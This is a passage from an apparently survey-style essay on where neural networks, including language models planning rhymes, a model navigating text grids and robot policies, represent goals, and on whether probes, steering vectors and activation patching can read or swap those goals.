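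Cloud and colleagues explain this by an effect they call absorption. Once a module has begun to handle a behaviour, it also contributes in unlabelled episodes, so the rest of the network has less need to learn it. They saw something similar in a language model when they routed learning about the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, and that number also came to represent related words such as "Sacramento". Adding to it made the model write about California.

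The diamond and ghost modules separate two goals from each other, but not from navigation. Each module receives the whole state of the grid and can learn its own way to navigate, and the two share only a final layer. A third kind of target would need further training, so the method is better suited to removing an unwanted behaviour than to giving an agent a new goal. Cloud and colleagues also warn that a network will not always behave coherently after losing a module.

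### Subgoal controllers in a frozen network

A network can develop something close to a goal slot even without a goal input. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. Some agents moved through a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The training data did not include the agents' goals, but inferring them would help a network predict the actions.

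In the grid version, linear probes could read the agent's current subgoal from the residual stream, and they became more confident as the agent's moves revealed where it was heading. The researchers then froze the network's weights and trained a small controller for each subgoal. A controller changes the residual stream vector *e* by

*e* ← *e* + *U e*,

where *U* is a matrix specific to that subgoal. By switching controllers in the right order, they made the frozen networks complete longer sequences than any in training, with the subgoals in new orders. Success rates were high in both environments.

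The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal all the way to the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into an action. The maze-solving network had a similar limit, since its later layers had already combined the target with the route.

This experiment is stronger evidence of reusable skill than the grafts in Craftax. Each controller is a simple linear edit, so it is unlikely to contain the ability to walk or avoid walls, and the frozen network must supply most of that ability. The experiment is weaker evidence of generality, because every subgoal was familiar from training and each controller needed demonstrations labelled with the correct subgoal.

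The researchers removed the need for labels by adding a second network, the metacontroller, which learned which controllers to apply and when to switch between them. It switched almost exactly when the subgoal changed. But when they trained the main network and the metacontroller together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. Joint training improved its own objective but did not produce subgoal representations that a controller could use, as learning to predict other agents' actions had.

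## Rhyming in language models: choosing the last word and writing toward it

Language models also learn by predicting what comes next, and they have no separate input for the word that should end a sentence. They may still choose that word early. Rhyming couplets are useful for testing this because the last word of the second line is a target that the earlier words in the line have to lead to. An experimenter can tell from the first line how the target should sound and roughly where it will come, and the model has to write several other words before it gets there.

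A model could write the second line of a couplet in two ways. It could improvise, writing any sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the end, at the risk that no rhyming word makes sense there. Or it could pick the last word in advance and write the line to suit it. Both methods could produce the same line, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two parts of planning. In forward planning, a model represents a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose those words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires causal evidence of both. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, it was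 planning forward. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this example involves no backward planning.

If an experimenter swaps the represented word and the model ends its line with the new one, the target can be swapped. If the words leading up to the ending also change to suit it, the model has planned toward the new target.

### Rabbit, habit and green

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a transcoder with 30 million units, called features. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. They then traced which features activated which others to produce a particular output word.

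Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found important features at the line break, the token that separates the two lines. Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

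The researchers tested this by editing the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end on "habit" instead, in lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The earlier words changed too. In the original line, "like a starving" leads up to an animal, and in the trace for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. The researchers also suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature found in another poem. Doing this at the line break changed the last word, but doing it at any other token had no effect.

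The researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and its second line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Other lines were more strained, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

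The edit set the ending directly, and the model wrote toward "green" even though this broke the rhyme. Because "green" rhymes with neither "light" nor "Claude", the edit can't have worked by misrepresenting the sound the model had to match, the way a false cheese location misled the mouse. The "green" feature is also active when the word appears in ordinary text, so the model seems to use its general representation of a word as the target. If so, many other words might work as targets too, though the 25-poem test used only two.

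Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also describe their published examples as successes and report that the tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders could not repeat the work because Anthropic has not released the model or the transcoder, so three later studies used models that anyone can download.

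### Steering one token in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used no transcoder. For each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they used Claude to write 105 first lines and kept 20 of them for testing. To steer a couplet from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the model's activations at one position over the other 85 lines in each family and calculated

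*v* = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing").

They added *v* to the residual stream at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and the model then wrote the second line as usual. For each model and pair of rhyme families, they used the layer and position that worked best.

The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. Only the models weakest at rhyming, such as the smallest Gemma3 model before instruction tuning, did substantially worse. For example, after the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, well before the rhyme.

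To measure backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the second line of each couplet and had the model complete that line without the first line in the prompt. For a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the prompt no longer contained the rhyme word "brick". If the model still tended to write "trick", the earlier words in the second line must have made that ending likely.

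All 23 models restored the right rhyme family more often than chance. Lines the models wrote under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. This is good evidence that changing the target rhyme also changed the words leading up to it, but the test does not show how early in the line the change began. A model that improvised until the last few words and then chose a stock phrase would also pass the test, because "every" alone makes "trick" more likely.

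The mechanism in Gemma2 9B suggests that much of the preparation comes late. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the output only toward the end of the second line. In four couplets, Maar and colleagues copied only these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one. This recovered between 59 and 93 per cent of steering's effect on the model's preference between the two continuations.

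Steering toward a particular word was harder than steering toward a sound. When the researchers tried to steer a model toward either "night" or "light", which both rhymed with the first line, they could change the word's probability by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. In these models, the target at the end of the first line seems to be mostly a rhyme sound, whereas Haiku's target at the line break could be a whole word.

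### Does the new line suit its new ending?

Hanna and Ameisen applied a stricter test to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model completed about 60 per cent of the couplets with an exact rhyme, or about 80 per cent if matching vowels also counted as a rhyme.

Using transcoders, the researchers traced how the larger models do this. A model shows little sign of planning when it begins the second line. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line activate and make the model attend to the end of the first line. This carries the rhyme sound into the second line, where it influences the choice of the last word. When the researchers boosted the end-of-line features near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two words early.

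The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and inserted features from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This is a substantial share, since even the 14B model rhymed only 60 per cent of the time without the edit. The rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, which may have weakened the edit.

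Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model had prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the line it wrote under steering and from its original line, then had the model finish both while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to fit the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often from the steered line than from the original. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both.

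Steering had changed the words in between. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the originals sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling. So the new target affected the words leading up to it, but those changes didn't make the target noticeably easier to reach.

The researchers did find signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer the models' continuations of simple children's stories, the 14B model sometimes adapted the words before the target word, as in "had a recurring dream". But at most about 10 per cent of its outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and showed this adaptation.

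### Rhymes that a model stores but does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where a model stores the rhyme while it writes. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained linear probes to predict the second line's last word from the activations at the line break. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline based only on word frequency. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens later on average, probes at the line break did far better. In the largest model of each family, they also clearly outperformed probes that used activations at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma-3 models, this difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

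Activation patching did not support the widespread planning at the line break that these results suggest. Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from one run into the other and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. The results below are from copying the activations at every layer for a single token.

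| Model | Couplets that switched after patching the last word of the first line | Couplets that switched after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The other large models also stored the rhyme there, but replacing it there had almost no effect because they took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In these models, the line break probably contains the rhyme because it attends to the preceding word, whether or not later computation uses the result.

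Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In early layers, patching the last word worked well and patching the line break did not. Around layer 30 this reversed, and patching the line break worked best at layer 33, where it switched 63 per cent of couplets. By that depth, the model has copied the rhyme to the line break, and it reads the rhyme from there while writing the second line.

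Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying. The researchers ran the original prompt with only the last word's activations replaced and recorded what the five heads wrote to the line break. They then reran the unmodified prompt and inserted only those outputs. The rhyme switched 57 per cent of the time, which is about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in layer 33. In a simpler version of the test, patching the top three heads together had almost no effect, and patching randomly chosen sets of heads had none.

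These figures are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95 per cent interval for the peak runs from 48 to 78 per cent. But the contrast with the other models is too large to be explained by this imprecision. Steering vectors, which the researchers calculated from many more prompts, also worked at the line break in Gemma-3-27B but not in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

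Hanna and Ameisen found another case where probes can read information that a model hardly uses. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and probes on the prompt's last token could often predict the animal. But when they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time.

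### Changing the target or changing the first line

Most of the successful edits to open models were at the last word of the first line, which determines what the second line should rhyme with. These edits may have changed the model's information about the first line rather than its goal. If an experimenter replaces the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" in an early layer, the model still aims to rhyme with the first line, but behaves as though that line had ended in "fear". Editing the cheese's location in the mouse's network had much the same effect.

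Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word typically worked best in the lower layers, as this interpretation would predict. Their vectors seem to contain more than a word's identity, because they average over many lines that end in different words. But a rhyme sound is also a property of the first line, and a model has to represent it to improvise a rhyme as well as to plan one.

Edits at the line break are somewhat better evidence of a stored target, because the line break has no sound of its own and the model must have put the rhyme information there. In Gemma-3-27B, that information could still be a copied fact about the first line. The clearest case where this explanation fails is the "green" experiment in Haiku, because the ending doesn't rhyme with the first line. An equivalent experiment in an open model would inject a word that doesn't rhyme and check whether the model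 writes a sensible line leading up to it.

Gemma-3-27B also keeps the rhyme in more than one place. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the word before the line break, to the line break itself, or to both. The model failed to rhyme well only when both were blocked. Editing only the line break is therefore incomplete, because the old target is still available at the word before it. This may be why steering at the line break worked slightly less well.

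### Why the verdicts differ

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen, however, conclude that even a 14B model rarely plans several words ahead, and Ma and Rui found a causally active planning site at the line break in only one of their models. The measurements in these papers conflict much less than these statements do.

Part of the difference comes from where each team intervened. Lindsey and colleagues concentrated on the line break. Maar and colleagues intervened at both the line break and the last word. Intervening at the last word worked in every model, but intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2, but their results for the other families agree. The same model can therefore be classed as steerable in one study and as lacking a planning site at the line break in another.

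The teams also differed in what they counted as evidence that the route had adapted. The evidence from Haiku is a set of examples in which the wording changed to suit the new ending. Maar and colleagues removed the first line in their regeneration test, so only the words of the second line could lead to the rhyme, and even slight preparation would be detectable. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering strongly toward the new rhyme. That steering might produce the rhyme after almost any wording, which would hide a modest difference between the two lines. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhyme, so their patching results address forward planning but not the route.

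These open models probably do adapt their wording to the rhyme, mostly within a few words of the end. Adapting this late would be enough to pass the regeneration test, and it is consistent with the attention heads in Gemma2 9B and phrases such as "in the night" in Qwen-3.

Planning also grew stronger with model size in both studies that measured this, and Maar and colleagues found that instruction tuning strengthened it too. But size does not explain every difference between models, since Gemma2 9B uses the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Nobody has identified what in the Gemma models' design or training causes this.

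Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for Haiku's mechanism in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. Injecting a word's feature at the line break usually made that word the first word of the next line, as in 703 of 720 lines in one set from Gemma 2 2B. The effect did not last until the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced all the model's activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines with this edit and 4 without it, which is not a clear difference. Jacopin thinks this limits where the Haiku result applies but does not refute it. These results agree with the near-zero effects that Ma and Rui found at the line break in small models.

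### A more capable model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model than Haiku. They introduced a method for translating activations into text. One copy of a language model describes an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first copy to write informative descriptions.

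Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the descriptions showed Opus 4.6 planning to end the couplet with "rabbit". According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the paper, the description came from the line break and also included "habit" as a fallback. If so, Opus 4.6 had the same two candidates at the line break as Haiku did.

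To test whether this plan affected the output, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They reconstructed activations from the old and new descriptions and used the difference as a steering vector at the line break. The model then wrote "ferocious mouse" instead of ending on "rabbit", according to besthub.dev's *How Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Open the LLM Black Box*.

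This suggests that the mechanism found in Haiku persists in stronger models. Like "green", "mouse" breaks the rhyme. But this edit is harder to interpret than the "green" injection because it also replaced the carrots with cheese, and the model might have chosen a mouse partly because the poem now seemed to be about cheese. The example is also a single couplet, public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes invent details, so the steering result is more trustworthy than the description alone.

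### One planner or many?

If a language model worked like corridor agent B, it would have one slot for the target word and one procedure for writing toward whatever word the slot contained. The same parts of the network would then prepare for a rhyme, the answer to a question and a noun that needs a particular article. Researchers can test this by comparing which parts the network uses for each task.

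Hanna and Ameisen used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be completed with "an accountant". The model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun, so the target noun affects the word before it. The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a". In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features that promoted "an".

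Setting the features for the planned noun (such as "accountant") to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither edit had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default, which requires no plan. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so the noun features promote "an" largely through intermediate features rather than directly.

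Another study, *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), found that activations at the point where a model chooses between "a" and "an" contain a forecast of the word that follows. In late layers, the actual word was among the forecast's top five candidates about 90 per cent of the time. This is evidence only that the forecast can be read from the activations, but the experiments on Qwen-3 suggest that models use such a forecast.

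Planning a noun before choosing "a" or "an" did not carry over reliably to similar tasks. Small Qwen-3 models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", the researchers found few planning features, and editing them had little effect. The 14B model plans for "an accountant" but shows little backward planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, and sooner for tasks that are common and matter more to their training score.

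Maar and colleagues compared rhyming with question answering more directly. Steering a model from "heart" toward "eye" at the end of a question also shifted its article from "a" to "an", so both kinds of planning were present. Although the circuits for the two tasks have a similar structure, the heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contributed little to question answering, where a different head in a later layer seemed particularly important.

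Hanna and Ameisen also tested targets outside their usual task. They took the features that represented nouns in the article task and boosted them while the models continued ordinary stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. Preparing for the target seems to depend on mechanisms that the article task activates and a story often does not. If the models had a single planner, inserting the target should have been enough to make them prepare for it.

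Some of the machinery may be common to several tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), a model had to write a sentence of a given length that ended in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". It almost always got the length exactly right for sentences of up to ten words. The paper traces this to attention heads that help the model count down, and finds that the model also uses them in other tasks. Keeping track of how many words remain is useful whatever the last word is.

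Language models therefore seem to have something between one general planner and a separate system for every task. They can use the same representation of a word in many contexts, and tasks may share components such as a countdown, but the connections that make earlier words suit a later one differ from task to task. Changing the rhyme target in such a model would not change its targets in other tasks, and finding the rhyme circuit would not show an experimenter where to set a destination for a model navigating a grid.

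Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training gives models little incentive to develop a more general planner. During training, the model predicts each word of an existing text, so even if it fails to predict "an", it still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant". A model trained with reinforcement learning has to continue from its own mistakes, which may create more pressure to plan. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively, so planning in the strongest current models may be less piecemeal than it was in Qwen-3.

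## A language model finding its way through a grid

A language model writing a couplet has to work out its target from the first line, but when a model acts as an agent, someone usually writes the target into its prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied how GPT-OSS-20B pursues a goal given in its prompt. OpenAI released this model, which has about 20 billion parameters, for anyone to download in 2025.

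The prompt contains a grid drawn in text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal. The model's instructions are to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The model writes out some reasoning and then outputs up, down, left or right. A program makes the move and sends back the updated grid. The grids range from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes.

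The researchers showed the model the whole grid because partly hidden grids caused problems for both it and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time. When squares stayed hidden until the agent came near them, both models backtracked needlessly and walked toward dead ends they had already seen.

### A useless key

The agent chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the starting square with the goal. The mouse would probably have done worse in some rotated mazes, because it is drawn to the top-right corner. The language model seems to have no such bias toward one corner.

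The agent does seem to be drawn to keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short, and one had a useless key. The agent collected this key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas an agent indifferent to keys would probably have done so about half the time.

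Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from training. In games, keys usually lead to progress, and a model trained on a lot of text about games may tend to collect them even when the prompt gives it no reason to.

The prompt may also have contributed. For these grids, it described how keys work, emphasized that the agent must collect the key before it can open the door, and included an example grid with a key and a door. Wrong moves also made up only about 3 per cent of all moves in the maze without a door, and some of them would have led toward the key by chance.

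Whatever its cause, the agent's attraction to the key shows a limit of the easiest way to retarget it, which is to write a different goal in the prompt. The new goal determines where the agent usually ends up, but other attractions can still influence its route.

### A blurred map of the grid

The researchers looked for the goal inside the model by recording its activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. Running the probe on every square produces a map of the grid.

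A small neural network probe labelled 75.7 per cent of squares correctly on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The neural network probe often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal and missed many walls, but its best estimate of the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the linear probe is a weak test of this. The probe can only add a contribution from the coordinates to one from the activations, so the squares it labels as walls in any given grid must form a single block without gaps. It therefore could not have reproduced a maze, regardless of how the model stored the walls.

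The decoded map can help explain the agent's mistakes. If the model represents the goal on the left when it is actually on the right, a step to the left is wrong on the true grid but consistent with seeking the goal. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were correct on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

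Some wrong moves would fit the decoded map by chance, though, especially in open grids, where two of the four directions often lead toward the goal. The decoded map also predicts the agent's moves slightly worse than the true grid does. About 87 per cent of moves were optimal on the true grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded one. An accurate record of the model's beliefs should predict its moves at least as well as the true grid does.

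The researchers suggest that this happened because they had reduced an imprecise goal location to a single square. When they accepted moves that suited any of several likely locations, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid did. But this looser standard would improve the fit of almost any map.

### What changes during reasoning

The researchers also recorded activations after the model had finished reasoning, just before it answered. The map's accuracy had fallen from 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy of a second probe, which predicted the agent's next move, had risen from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent.

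This second probe predicted ten moves at once, so it could not build a plausible route by extending its own earlier guesses. It predicted sequences of up to four moves better from activations taken after the reasoning, and longer sequences better from activations taken before it. Even with the activations from before the reasoning, it got only 7.3 per cent of five-move sequences right, though random guessing would get about 0.1 per cent.

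Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the grid and a rough route to selecting the next move. The model may still have access to information that is missing from the last three tokens, because its prompt and reasoning remain in the context and later tokens can attend to them.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when the same model settles on a move by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing it to answer. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The model could also represent a fact correctly and still act against it. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen.

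### Moving the goal inside the model

Arghal and colleagues used activation patching to test whether changing the model's internal representation of the goal's location would redirect the agent. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent, and kept the pairs where the model chose an optimal move on each grid and no single move was optimal for both. They then copied activations from one run into the other.

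They patched four places: all the grid tokens, only the squares that differed, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it. Patching one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token immediately before the answer. In a control where the best move was the same on both grids, the agent's move never changed in 144 attempts, so the patches did not simply disrupt the model.

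The successful patches are of limited use for retargeting because neither reveals a single place where an experimenter could write a new goal and leave the model to plan a route. Replacing the grid tokens' activations at every layer gives later tokens much the same information as a new prompt with the goal moved. Replacing, at every layer, the activations of the token just before the answer comes close to inserting a decision the model has already made.

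The failed patches also don't show that the goal is entangled with planning. Suppose corridor agent B kept its target in two slots and went to cell 5 whenever either contained 5. Changing one slot would have no effect, even though the goal and the movement rule were completely separate. GPT-OSS-20B has at least as much redundancy, since the goal's location appears in the prompt and probably in the reasoning too. For example, a patch just after the reasoning leaves in place all the earlier text, which still supports the old move.

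The experiment also tested only layers 7, 15 and 23, so a suitable layer might lie between or before them. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in language models, reports that patching middle layers reliably shifted the models' answers toward a different route. The failure in this experiment, which covered one model and one task, is therefore not a general rule.

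### Editing the reasoning instead

Okcu and colleagues compared edits to GPT-OSS-20B's activations with edits to its written reasoning, using a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. They chose up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could predict how decided the model was. Adding a steering vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal size. Replacing all the activations for those tokens at the best layer produced the intended move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

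Changing the text worked much better. The researchers appended a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5 per cent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

The inserted sentence gave strong control over a single move but not over the goal, because it supplied the model with a conclusion and left the goal square where it was in the prompt. The model would presumably head for the original goal again once the program sent the next grid, much as the Sokoban network returned to a better plan when researchers stopped editing it.

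Outside grids too, being able to read information from a model does not always mean that changing it will change the model's behavior. The rhyme information that several models stored at the line break but barely used is one example. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in Gemma that a linear probe could read but that did not reliably control the model's choices about risk. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the layer where a probe works best is often not the layer where steering works best. According to *Lagged Coupling* (2026), representations tend to become readable during training before they become useful for steering, and this lag does not shrink in larger models.

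### Robots whose goals can be edited

Edits have succeeded in robot policies built on language models. These policies, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA. Ten tasks in their simulation shared one scene, so only the instruction determined what the robot should do.

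Adding a fixed vector to the instruction's tokens at layer 8 made the robot complete a different task in 12 of 18 runs. At layers 12 to 20, fixed vectors and patches to the prompt failed in all 158 runs. This seems to be because the information moves from the instruction's tokens to the last token of the prompt. The robot's first output depends mainly on the instruction's tokens up to about layer 12, and mainly on the last token from layer 16.

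Editing that last token was still not enough, because OpenVLA outputs each movement as a series of tokens. The edit changed the first token almost completely but barely affected the others, because they could still attend to the original instruction. When the researchers patched every output token at layer 24, the robot switched tasks in 15 of 18 runs. A similar problem could explain the failures in GPT-OSS-20B, which also generates many tokens after processing its goal.

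Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, redirected another robot model, π0.5, by changing the activations of a single word. The instruction still named one object, such as ketchup, but they replaced the sparse autoencoder features for that word with those for another, such as barbecue sauce. In their best scenes, the robot completed the other task in all 20 runs, about as often as when it received the other instruction in writing. A simple difference vector worked nearly as well in the scenes where they tried it.

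Unlike the edits to the mouse, this edit changes the goal, but it works only in early layers. Patching the goal word worked up to layer 6 when the instruction specified a location, but only up to layer 2 when it specified an object. An edit that early may do little more than replace one input word with another, much like rewriting the prompt. If GPT-OSS-20B also processes its goal in early layers, layer 7 could already have been too late to patch the grid.

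*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, by Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), tested whether editing robot models could supply a goal when there was no instruction. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and edited one layer of the part that processes language and images. This restored a chosen goal in four of five models. In π0.5, adding a single direction led to success in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 for a random direction and 139 for the real instruction. They did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

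π0.5 has a separate component, the action expert, that generates its movements, so its architecture encourages a division between choosing a goal and carrying it out. But the skill on the other side of that division may be quite rigid. Grant, Zhao and Wang recorded the action expert's late-layer activations while a real robot arm picked up an object, then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres and replayed the activations. The arm went to the old position in all 50 runs. Without the replay, it went to the object. The recorded activations therefore specified a place to reach for, and an experimenter could not have used them to make the arm seek that object wherever it was.

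These robots also had trouble avoiding goals that the prompt ruled out. When Srivastava and Aqlan told OpenVLA not to perform a task, it performed the task in 79 per cent of runs, about as often as it succeeded when told to do it. None of the ten instructions in its final training contained a negation, so naming a task may have been enough to trigger it. As with the useless key, a learned association with part of the prompt could outweigh the full instruction.

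### A compass in a taxi model

A transformer that learned only to navigate offers clearer evidence of separation. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studies a network trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The network receives tokens for the starting point, the destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn.

The researchers found a pair of directions in the residual stream that encodes which way the destination lies, which they call a goal compass. A separate mechanism favours turns that are legal at the current intersection. When they removed the compass, the share of long trips that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent, but about 99.5 per cent of turns were still legal. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi travelled that way over the next 12 turns, with a typical error of 18 degrees.

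An experimenter can therefore swap the compass without damaging the network's knowledge of the streets, but the compass controls only the direction of travel. The original destination is still in the prompt, and a different feature detects arrival. To send the taxi to a new address by changing the compass, the experimenter would have to keep updating it as the taxi moved and then signal the network to stop.

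## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below rates the nine cases on the five properties. "Partly shown" means a result holds only for some targets or situations, or has another plausible explanation. "Failed" means the evidence points against the property. The ratings concern the agent's target or objective, so an edit that changed only the route does not count as a swap.

| Case | Readable | Swappable | Competence-preserving | General | Complete |
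|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze mouse | Shown | Partly shown | Shown | Partly shown | Failed |
| Heist agent | Partly shown | Partly shown | Shown | Untested | Untested |
| Craftax agent | Failed | Partly shown | Shown | Untested | Untested |
| Sokoban network | Partly shown | Failed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Chess network | Partly shown | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Go program with search | Shown | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Failed |
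| Goal-conditioned policies | Shown | Shown | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown |
| Rhyming language models | Shown | Shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown |
| Language model in a grid | Partly shown | Failed | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Some of these ratings are judgement calls. The Go row describes programs whose users change the goal in the search settings, and a Go network without the search would get much the same ratings as the chess network. The Craftax agent counts as partly swappable because grafted weights redirected it, although edits to its activations did not. The Sokoban network counts as not swappable because edits to its next target square rarely worked, but nobody has tried to change its overall objective. The grid agent's rating is based on patching one layer at a time. Patching every layer did redirect it, but that is close to giving it a new prompt.

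### Reading, swapping and what remains

Researchers could read at least something about the goal in eight of the nine cases and swap it at least partly in six. The designers of the Go programs and the goal-conditioned policies built in a place for the goal. Without those two cases, the counts are six of seven and four of seven.

The gap is wider inside individual networks. The goal can often be read in places where editing it has no effect. For example, several large language models represent the rhyme at the line break, but only one of those that Ma and Rui patched relied on it there. The Craftax agent is the exception, because Bush redirected it without finding a readable goal.

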